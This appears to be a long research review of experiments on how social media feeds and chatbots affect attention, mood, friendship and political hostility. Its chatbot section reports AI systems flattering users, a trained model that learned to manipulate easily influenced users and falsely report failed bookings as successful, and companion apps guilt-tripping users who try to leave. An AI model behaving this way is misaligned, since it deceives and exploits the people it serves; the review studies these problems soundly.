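These effect sizes are the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person, so they are not strictly comparable with the standard deviations given elsewhere. The researchers compare the gain in attention to being ten years younger, which sounds impressive mostly because this ability declines slowly with age. In the first two weeks, 59% of people with the block improved on the test, compared with 46% of those still waiting for it.

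The waiting group's average score did not improve between its first two tests, which suggests that practice doesn't explain the gain. When that group later blocked the internet, its attention improved by a similar amount. This makes the result more convincing than most of the laboratory findings. The result also comes from a performance test rather than self-reports, which may improve just because people expect to feel better.

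Even so, participants could have tried harder on the test after two weeks of effort. Most wanted to cut down on their phone use, and they knew what the study was about. Only 119 of the 467 met the researchers' standard for keeping the block on, and their attention improved by 0.26, barely more than the 0.23 for everyone. If blocking the internet caused the improvement, people who stuck to it should have gained noticeably more. Perhaps cutting down was enough, since many people who failed to keep the block on still used their phones less. Or perhaps some of the improvement came from taking part in the study.

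Some participants also dropped out, and those who finished had better attention at the start than those who left. The attention results cover 244 of the original participants. The first group's scores stayed about the same in the two weeks after the block ended, although their phone use rose back to 265 minutes a day. The benefit may have lasted, but this also means that attention did not clearly get worse when the internet came back.

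Castelo and colleagues found that people slept slightly more, spent more time with others and outdoors, and felt more in control of themselves. These changes helped explain the better mood and mental health, but not the better attention. The researchers suggest that attention may have improved because people had more practice at doing one thing at a time.

### The algorithm, the format or the phone

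The trial cannot show that recommendation algorithms weaken attention, because it removed email, maps, games and news as well as feeds. The laboratory experiments mostly suggest that the format, rather than the algorithm, is responsible. Beijing students lost the benefit of extra preparation after watching a fixed set of clips that no algorithm had chosen for them, if that result holds up in a new analysis. The experiment with the chopped-up documentary used no personalisation. In the German experiment, people who scrolled through their own Twitter feeds for ten minutes remembered their intentions as well as before.

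The Douyin experiment described earlier comes closest to testing the algorithm by itself, because one group kept using the app without personalisation while another gave it up. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that cognitive ability did not change in either group. If personalisation steadily impaired cognitive ability, some recovery would be likely after a month without it. The group that gave up the app also went without its short videos, so the result counts against a large lasting effect of the video format as well.

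The experiment doesn't rule out a small gain. It was registered as a study of "cognitive skills", a broader category than the ability to stay on a dull task, and a gain the size of the one in the mobile internet trial would be easy to miss. Four weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of years of use.

To separate the algorithm from the format, researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of the same app, on the same phones and for the same number of minutes a day:

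| | Short clips | Long videos |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Chosen at random | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Researchers would compare the rows to measure the effect of personalisation and the columns to measure the effect of length. For at least several weeks, everyone would wear a wristband to record sleep and take attention tests in the morning, well after their last video. With one test per person, researchers would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the rows, and about 3,100 people for a difference of 0.1. A fifth group could keep its phones and mobile internet but use no video apps, so that researchers could estimate how much of the effect comes from the phone itself.

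An experiment that fixes everyone's viewing time would miss any harm the algorithm could cause by making people watch for longer. Suppose short clips disrupt concentration however they are chosen, and personalisation gets someone to watch for an hour instead of half an hour, until one in the morning. The format and the lost sleep would cause the harm, but the person would have avoided much of it without the algorithm. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment and let people watch for as long as they liked.

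## Effects on friendship, loneliness and hostility between groups

People may spend time on feeds that they would otherwise have spent with friends. Feeds could also weaken friendships because people now use Facebook and Instagram mainly to watch strangers, whereas they once used them mainly to keep up with people they knew.

### How strangers' videos replaced friends' posts

According to the November 2025 antitrust ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the share of time spent on friends' posts fell in about two years by almost a quarter on Facebook, to 17%, and by more than a third on Instagram, to 7%. So at the start of 2023, it was roughly 22% on Facebook and at least 10% on Instagram. Over those roughly two years, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

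The share of friends' content is similarly small when measured in posts instead of minutes. Original posts by friends make up less than 15% of the posts people see in Facebook's main feed and 5% on Instagram.

An internal Instagram presentation concluded that ranking was unlikely to explain the fall in friends' posts, and the judge agreed that the main cause was the move to group chats described earlier. The fall therefore shows that people have changed where they talk to their friends, but it doesn't show that they talk to them less. Friends who no longer appear in someone's feed may still be in touch with that person every day.

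Ranking may still have contributed indirectly. If strangers' videos fill the feed, fewer friends see and respond to a holiday photo, and the poster has less reason to share another. This is consistent with the ruling, in which the judge found that the rise of recommended video helped discourage public posting and that the lack of posts then pushed the apps further towards video. An analysis of how Instagram ranks existing posts would miss this effect, which would appear as a shortage of posts.

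### Whether feeds replace people or other screens

When people lose access to one feed, they mostly turn to another. When Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the largest share of the extra time people spent on other apps, followed by YouTube. Reels was still new, so the outage probably cut many people off from their friends' posts, and they watched strangers' videos instead. The figures cover only app use, so they leave out any phone calls to friends.

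John List, an economist who was Meta's expert witness, ran a longer test with 6,000 people. For four weeks he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. The people he paid cut their use by about two-thirds, and only web browsers gained more of that time than YouTube.

The largest study of this kind is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Before the 2020 American election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. More than a quarter of the participants provided usable records of the time they spent on each app on their phones.

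Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only nine minutes, so people spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and had no clear effect on total app time. People who left Facebook may have spent the remaining nine minutes watching television, which the records do not cover, rather than with friends. An earlier experiment in 2018 found that people who left Facebook did more offline, but it relied on their own reports of how they spent their time.

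Each feed seems to compete mainly with other feeds. But feeds as a group may well reduce the time people spend together, even if people who lose one feed just switch to another. When Castelo and colleagues had people completely block the internet on their phones, participants spent more time with others.

### Well-being after leaving Facebook or Instagram

People who left also felt slightly better. Allcott and colleagues asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and combined the answers into one index. The table compares their results with the 2018 experiment and with a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges.

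| Study | What changed | Effect on well-being or mental health, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 experiment | Four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 better |
| 2020 experiment | Five extra weeks without Facebook | 0.06 better |
| 2020 experiment | Five extra weeks without Instagram | 0.04 better |
| Spread across colleges, 2004–05 | Facebook arrived on campus | 0.085 worse |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. By comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. The Instagram result is also less certain than the Facebook one, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

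The 2020 experiment could have missed part of the benefit of leaving the platforms, because the comparison group also left for a week. If most of the gain comes in the first week and lasts, both groups would have had it. The participants were also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study and the researchers accepted only those willing to leave for $25 a week. This excluded the people who value the platforms most.

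*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges that had not. Facebook opened to each college as a whole, so the comparison does not depend on which students chose to join. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, and more of them said that poor mental health had affected their academic work. The researchers think the main reason is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

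Facebook had no News Feed at the time, so a recommendation algorithm can't have caused this harm. Students could envy their classmates just by looking through their profiles. A modern feed might make such comparisons worse by selecting the most impressive photos, or it might reduce them by showing people fewer posts from their friends.

### Trials of short breaks

Smaller trials tend to report bigger benefits from giving up social media. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier randomised trials in which people gave it up for at least a week. The average improvement in well-being, with more weight on the more precise trials, was 0.11 standard deviations. But a small trial can establish little. Two of the seven each lasted a week and had about 150 participants, and they found improvements of 0.47 and 0.02 standard deviations.

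*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025) describes a more recent trial, which had no randomly assigned comparison group. Researchers tracked the phone use and mood of 373 Americans aged 18 to 24 for two weeks, then invited them to take a week off social media. 295 agreed. By the end of the break, their symptoms of anxiety had fallen by 16%, depression by 25% and insomnia by 15%.

These improvements are about 0.4 standard deviations, several times the size of those in the randomised experiments in 2018 and 2020. Young adults may benefit more from a break. But people may also be keener to take one when they are having a bad week, and many of them would have felt better a week later anyway. Participants also knew they were taking a "detox", which may have led them to expect an improvement and report one. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from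 the break.

Loneliness did not change significantly. Participants spent slightly more time at home, and the phone data showed no clear change in how much they communicated, so they don't seem to have seen friends more during the break. The 2020 experiment did not report on loneliness. This leaves little evidence that a break makes people less lonely, and hiding toxic posts, as described earlier, made people lonelier.

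### The collective trap

The deactivation experiments take one person off a platform while most of their friends stay on it. That person escapes whatever they disliked about it but may also miss invitations, jokes and gossip. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) investigates what people would want if their friends left too. It defines a trap as a case where people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody did.

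In the summer of 2023, researchers asked American college students for the lowest payment they would accept to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would generate an offer. A student selected for the study would receive the offer only if it was higher than the amount they had named, so a student who named too high an amount could miss an offer they would have accepted.

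The students answered for three situations. The table gives the averages for people who used each platform.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Wants to receive $55 | Wants to receive $47 |
| The researchers have also offered other participating students money to leave | Wants to receive $39 | Wants to receive $37 |
| All participating students leave, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

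The payment users need to leave a platform falls from the first situation to the next because the platform is less useful with fewer friends on it. In the last situation, where everyone leaves, users would pay rather than need to be paid. The average TikTok user would need $55 to leave while everyone else stays, but would pay $24 to have everyone leave.

A little algebra shows how both answers can be sensible. Let *U* be what using TikTok is worth to a student, compared with a world where nobody on campus has it. Let *N* be what staying off TikTok is worth while everyone else uses it. The student uses TikTok if *U* is greater than *N*, and the price for leaving alone is the difference:

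price for leaving alone = *U* − *N*

For the average TikTok user, *U* is −$24 and the price is $55, so *N* must be −$79. Using TikTok is bad for this user, but being the only one without it is much worse. The same calculation for Instagram gives an *N* of −$53. Unlike the user in the System 1 and System 2 model, the students in this example have self-control and know what they want. Each makes the best choice available, but their choices together produce an outcome that many of them dislike.

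Two further results support this account. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of students who did not use TikTok would pay to have it off their campus. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps such as Google Maps, which people use regardless of whether their friends do. Students valued maps in every situation, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. A general dislike of technology companies is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

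Some students may still disapprove of TikTok in particular, and might pay to remove it because they think it wastes their classmates' time, even if they don't feel left out. The maps comparison does not test this, because few people think maps waste their friends' time. When the researchers asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. That difference makes sense if people use Instagram partly to keep up with friends and TikTok mostly to watch strangers' videos.

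The size of the trap is also uncertain. On average, Instagram users would pay to remove the platform, but only 46% would pay anything, so a minority with strong feelings must have driven the average. For TikTok, 60% of users would pay, but only 33% said in a separate question that they would prefer a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the survey answers as support for the payments, and students who offered more money were more likely to want the platform gone. But the two measures give different results on whether most TikTok users are in the trap.

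Participants also had to imagine a platform being removed from their campus, which was unlikely to happen. The researchers promised to remove it only if they recruited two-thirds of the students there, and the survey company they used had only about 7% of the students at these colleges on its panel. The Instagram participants put the chance of removal at about 45%. Students who thought it more likely were keener to have everyone leave, which suggests that doubt did not create the result. Only about half of the users invited were willing to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed to take part.

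Even with these doubts, the experiment undermines a common way of valuing platforms. Economists often add up what people would need to be paid to give a platform up, and a high total seems to prove that they benefit from it. In this experiment, part of that total is compensation for being left out, a harm the platform itself creates. The judge in the antitrust case made a similar inference from time spent. People's behaviour shows that they prefer using Instagram to being without it while their friends are there, but they may still wish it didn't exist.

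The trap is less clearly exploitation than the case of someone who scrolls for forty minutes and then regrets it. A student may stand by the decision to keep Instagram and regret only having to make it. The argument that this is exploitation is stronger if a company deliberately makes staying away unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to do this, and give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones. The colour does nothing for iPhone owners, but it makes anyone without an iPhone stand out.

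The trap also means that the deactivation experiments may understate what people would gain if everyone left, since someone who leaves alone misses out on what others still do there. The harm from Facebook at colleges, where it reached whole campuses, was about 40% larger than the benefit to people who left it individually in 2020. The trap could explain this gap, but the two studies are 15 years apart and only one was limited to students, so the gap could have other causes.

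### Hostility between political groups

Feeds may also affect how people feel about groups they don't belong to. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Participants used a browser extension that reordered their feeds, so the researchers did not need X's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and for ten days the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'.

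The researchers measured feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Moving hostile posts down raised people's ratings by about two points, and moving those posts up lowered ratings by a similar amount. The researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Someone who had rated the other party at 20 would now rate it at about 22, a change few people would notice in themselves. But reordering posts produced this change in only ten days, while people otherwise used the platform as normal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ranking can influence hostility between parties, but weaker evidence of how much ranking matters over years, because the effect might build up with longer exposure or disappear as people get used to the new feed.

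The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues also doesn't show that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile, since it compared X's feed with altered versions of it. Other evidence conflicts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking favoured tweets that attacked political opponents, which should make people colder towards those opponents if Piccardi and colleagues are right. Yet in the experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off, some political opinions changed but affective polarisation did not. Polarisation also did not change when Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed in 2020.

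These results may differ because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and left the rest of the feed largely alone. Switching to a chronological feed changes nearly everything at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones, which could have had opposite effects on hostility that cancelled out. The presidential campaign may also have made people on X more responsive in 2024 than in the summer of 2023.

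Making a feed calmer could harm the people who read it. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts in their experiment, anxiety and depression rose most among people who regarded the other party as threatening, evil or less than human. So the people whose hostility most needs reducing may be the ones who miss hostile posts most. Moving posts down the feed, which is gentler than hiding them, might avoid some of this harm, but researchers would need to measure hostility and mental health in the same experiment to find out.

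### The sceptics' case

The average effects are small. Leaving Facebook for weeks improves mood by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and reordering hostile posts changes feelings by two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Both effects are far too small to explain a national rise in depression or political hatred. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, for example, psychological distress worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about six times the estimated benefit of leaving Instagram for people of that age.

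This is a good reason not to blame feeds for everything, but the comparison has limits. Allcott and colleagues warn that it cannot show how much of the national trend Instagram caused, because one person's five weeks away is very different from a whole country's adoption of the app over 15 years. Small average effects also matter more when a platform is very large. Facebook has more than 3 billion users, so an effect too small for any individual to notice could still push a large number of them into or out of serious distress.

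The sceptics have a stronger case when they say that most of this research does not isolate the algorithm. Someone who leaves Facebook gives up adverts, groups, birthday reminders and arguments with relatives as well as ranked posts. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, which covers the same deactivation experiment, reports that leaving either platform also reduced political participation. The college study measured harm from a version of Facebook that had no feed, and the collective trap would exist on a platform that showed posts in chronological order, as long as everyone's friends were there.

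Among the experiments on hostility, only those that changed the ranking while people stayed on the platform give much evidence about algorithms. Most lasted between ten days and three months, and a later section covers a test of alternative rankings that ran for six months. Hardly anyone has run the equivalent experiment on loneliness or friendship. Researchers could show some people more of their friends' posts, keep the app and the time spent on it the same, and ask after a few months whether they felt closer to those friends. Facebook came close when it tested raising friends' content by 20%, but the ruling reports only the effect on time spent.

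The effects also differ between people. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.11 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Leaving Facebook improved mood more among people over 35 than among younger people. Both patterns are plausible but need confirming, because the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

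Teenagers seem to vary too. *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study in which 479 Dutch teenagers reported daily for 100 days on their social media use, well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For nearly 60% of them, heavier use went with worse results on at least two of the three measures and better results on none. Another 14% or so had a mix of better and worse results.

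More time on TikTok, YouTube and, to a lesser extent, Instagram generally went with worse results, while more time on WhatsApp and Snapchat, which teenagers use mainly to message friends, went with neutral or better ones. This fits the idea that recommended videos do less for friendship than conversation does, but Bernard notes that the study cannot establish cause and effect. Teenagers will probably message their friends more on days when they already feel close to them, and may watch more TikTok when they already feel miserable. Allcott and colleagues applied similar methods to their own data, following the same people over time but ignoring the random assignment, and got unreliable results that were sometimes the opposite of the experiment's.

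## Chatbots and AI-made feeds tuned to user approval

A recommender system can only choose from existing posts and videos, whereas a chatbot writes its answer for the person who asked. The company that trains the chatbot can therefore influence the content itself, including how far it agrees with that person. For example, a feed might show someone who has quarrelled with their sister an angry video about families, while a chatbot can tell them that they were right in that particular quarrel.

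### Training on thumbs and return visits

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes answers to many prompts, software rates each answer using several "reward signals", and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a ranking score shape a feed.

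Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a 30% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 60% chance. If a thumbs-up counts half as much as quality, the frank answer wins by 0.95 to 0.90. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.20 to 1.10, and training pushes the model towards flattery. (The numbers are invented.)

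A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, because the user is judging the answer. But people usually give it moments after reading, before they can know whether the advice was good and when they may still be pleased by flattery. Asking for ratings this early is therefore not enough to avoid the problems of optimising for engagement.

Companies can also train chatbots on signs that people will keep talking or come back. Chai Research, which makes a companion app, reported in 2023 that it had trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a conversation going. The app generated several drafts of each reply and rejected those with low scores, ranking them roughly as a feed ranks posts. In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

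### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them too much. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

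The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI has not published a test that removes one change at a time, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the chatbot's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. As in the model of a user with two minds, the measurements could not distinguish an answer that pleased people from one that helped them. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems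 of this kind even when A/B tests look good.

### What companies say about time and adverts

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, but did look at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. In January 2026, when it announced plans to test adverts in ChatGPT, it repeated that it did not optimise for time spent and said adverts would not influence answers. The following month Anthropic said its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of adverts.

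A company's promise not to optimise its chatbot for time spent rules out one bad target but does little to prevent flattery. A chatbot can give a pleasing answer in two minutes, and if that brings the user back the next day, the company would count it as a success.

### Learning whom to flatter

Because a chatbot writes for one person at a time, training can also teach it to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging harmful habits in some users because they rewarded it for doing so. It also learned to tell users that failed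 bookings had succeeded, since they could not see the error.

The researchers then made only some of the users easy to influence and hinted at this in the users' background information. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while giving the others sensible answers.

A simple calculation shows why so few easily influenced users are enough. Suppose these users approve of a harmful answer 90% of the time and a sensible one 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of the harmful answer 10% of the time and the sensible one 70% of the time.

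| Who gets the harmful answer | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 11.6% |
| Nobody | 69.2% |
| Only the 2% | 70.4% |

Training favours the third policy, although that policy raises average approval by only about one percentage point. A company looking at the average would see a slightly better product. The chatbot can gain approval in a single reply by using a weakness the person already has, whereas the recommenders in the models of preference shift need to change people's tastes over many rounds.

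Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to flag the manipulative models. Mixing in safety training reduced the manipulation only a little, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes made it subtler.

The simulated users were easier to sort than real ones would be, because the researchers wrote gullibility or independence into the users' descriptions. Williams and colleagues also call one of their set-ups unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

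### Agreeable answers and quarrels

The evidence about ordinary flattery is better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

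Those figures count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For everyday requests for advice, the typical model gave a clear verdict on about 885 of 3,027 questions, so the comparison leaves out most of its answers. The Reddit posts were selected so that the human approval rate was zero, so any sympathy from a model counted as excess.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse their actions or not to. The table shows how agreeable replies changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales in the first imagined-dispute experiment and in the live chat.

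| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeable chatbot more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. A friendlier tone made no difference to these social judgements. People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but this made no difference to their judgements either, so labelling replies as AI-written would do little to protect people from flattery.

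One reason may be that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often. Someone who hears only about their own feelings has less cause to consider the other person's.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from agreement making them less so. The researchers also heard only one side of the real quarrels, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The paper's title refers to dependence, but participants had just one conversation with the chatbot and then said they would use it again. That gives companies a reason to keep flattery, but doesn't show that people come to rely on it.

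### Company without the risk of rejection

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI appeal to people's wish to feel socially safe. They reply at any hour, and a user can confess something embarrassing without worrying that a friend will repeat it or think less of them. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of the young people who had a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Fear of judgement could explain this, but so could the companion's constant availability.

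The strongest evidence that AI companions help concerns the minutes after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after daily chats for a week. After a chat, ratings fell by about 7.6 points from an average of 36.6, more than people predicted. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, though the paper notes that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring.

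Longer trials have not found much lasting benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes one that assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises its results. Among 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. However, with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most effects of giving up social media.

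In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT working with OpenAI, ran a larger experiment with 981 adults. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices. Overall, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

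In one study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. They did randomly assign people to use text or one of two voices, and the emotionally expressive voice raised average use from 4.4 to 6.2 minutes a day. At the same amount of use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.05 standard deviations or less. But because the voice increased use, this comparison misses part of its effect.

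Longer-term results are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study was observational, and only 439 of its 1,182 initial participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts, but this cannot fully make up for the missing answers from the other 743.

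There is still a reasonable case for companion chatbots for some isolated people. Someone who is housebound or recently widowed may have no other company for the evening, and an hour of relief is worth having even if it doesn't last until morning. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots have helped prevent suicide. An average effect near zero could also hide benefits for these people and harm to others who start declining invitations. Testing this would require a trial that recruited isolated people and followed them for months, with a comparison group offered some other form of company.

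### What the Gallup survey can and cannot establish

Gallup, the polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed young people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) puts the sample at more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian report on the survey, gives 15,925. About 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Around 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship.

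People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to AI, or AI may take up time people would have spent with friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also lead to both.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 teenagers have just moved. Of those 200, 60% are lonely and 60% use a companion chatbot. Of the other 800, 20% are lonely and 20% use one. Suppose also that, within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely. Across all 1,000, 37% of users would still be lonely, compared with 24% of non-users, even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A chatbot could even reduce loneliness while its users remained lonelier than average, just as people who take painkillers tend to be in more pain than people who don't.

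Gallup's researchers say that their findings cannot show the direction of cause and effect. Other circumstances also matter. Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship covered by the survey were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that home safety, household finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to young people's well-being than online habits were.

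In the same survey, six in ten participants said they often or always scrolled through feeds when lonely, and those who did rated it almost as helpful as others rated seeing a friend in person. But people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Scrolling may relieve loneliness temporarily without preventing it.

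### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps go further than autoplay and try to persuade users who have already decided to leave to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps 200 times each, with GPT-4o playing a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. These included attempts to make the user feel guilty for leaving and hints about something the user would miss.

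| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people end a chat. The audit does not establish why the other apps' replies discouraged users from leaving. Their makers may have written these replies deliberately or trained the models to prolong chats, but the models could also have picked up clingy dialogue from fiction.

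The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained the longer stays after this reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every type of manipulative reply. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of 250 people who had kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

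This comes closer to exploitation than most of what feeds do, because the person has just said they want to leave. But the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half, and only 12% to 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined included a goodbye. Companies may also lose users, because the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

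### Feeds of AI-made video

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, a similar app. In both products, people typed a description, a model made the video and a recommendation algorithm determined who saw it. They therefore worked more like TikTok with AI-generated clips than like a chatbot that composes something for one viewer. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, less than six months after its release.

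AI-made videos also appear in ordinary feeds, where they compete with everything else for clicks and watch time. Someone who can make a hundred versions of a video cheaply can post them all and copy whichever one people watch longest. Upworthy did this with headlines a decade earlier, but a person had to write each one.

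## What changes when the ranking, the design or the law changes

Most of the experiments described so far removed something, such as autoplay, personalisation, hostile posts or the whole app. Fewer experiments have kept the full feed and changed what the ranking optimises for. The largest of these, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months.

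### Five rankings on three platforms

The researchers held a competition for ideas, had a panel of academics judge the entries, and tested three of the entries alongside two rankings they chose themselves. The sample was 9,386 American adults who used at least one of the platforms on a desktop computer and kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension sent the first posts on each page, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, replace or add to them before the person saw them. For a comparison group of about 2,700 people, the server returned the posts unchanged. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, so it covered the presidential election and inauguration.

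Two of the rankings changed only the order of posts and comments. Uprank Bridging favoured those that software scored highly for reasoning, compassion, respect, curiosity, personal stories and shared interests. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic started from the same average but subtracted points for divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering and scapegoating, and for toxicity, such as insults and threats:

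score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

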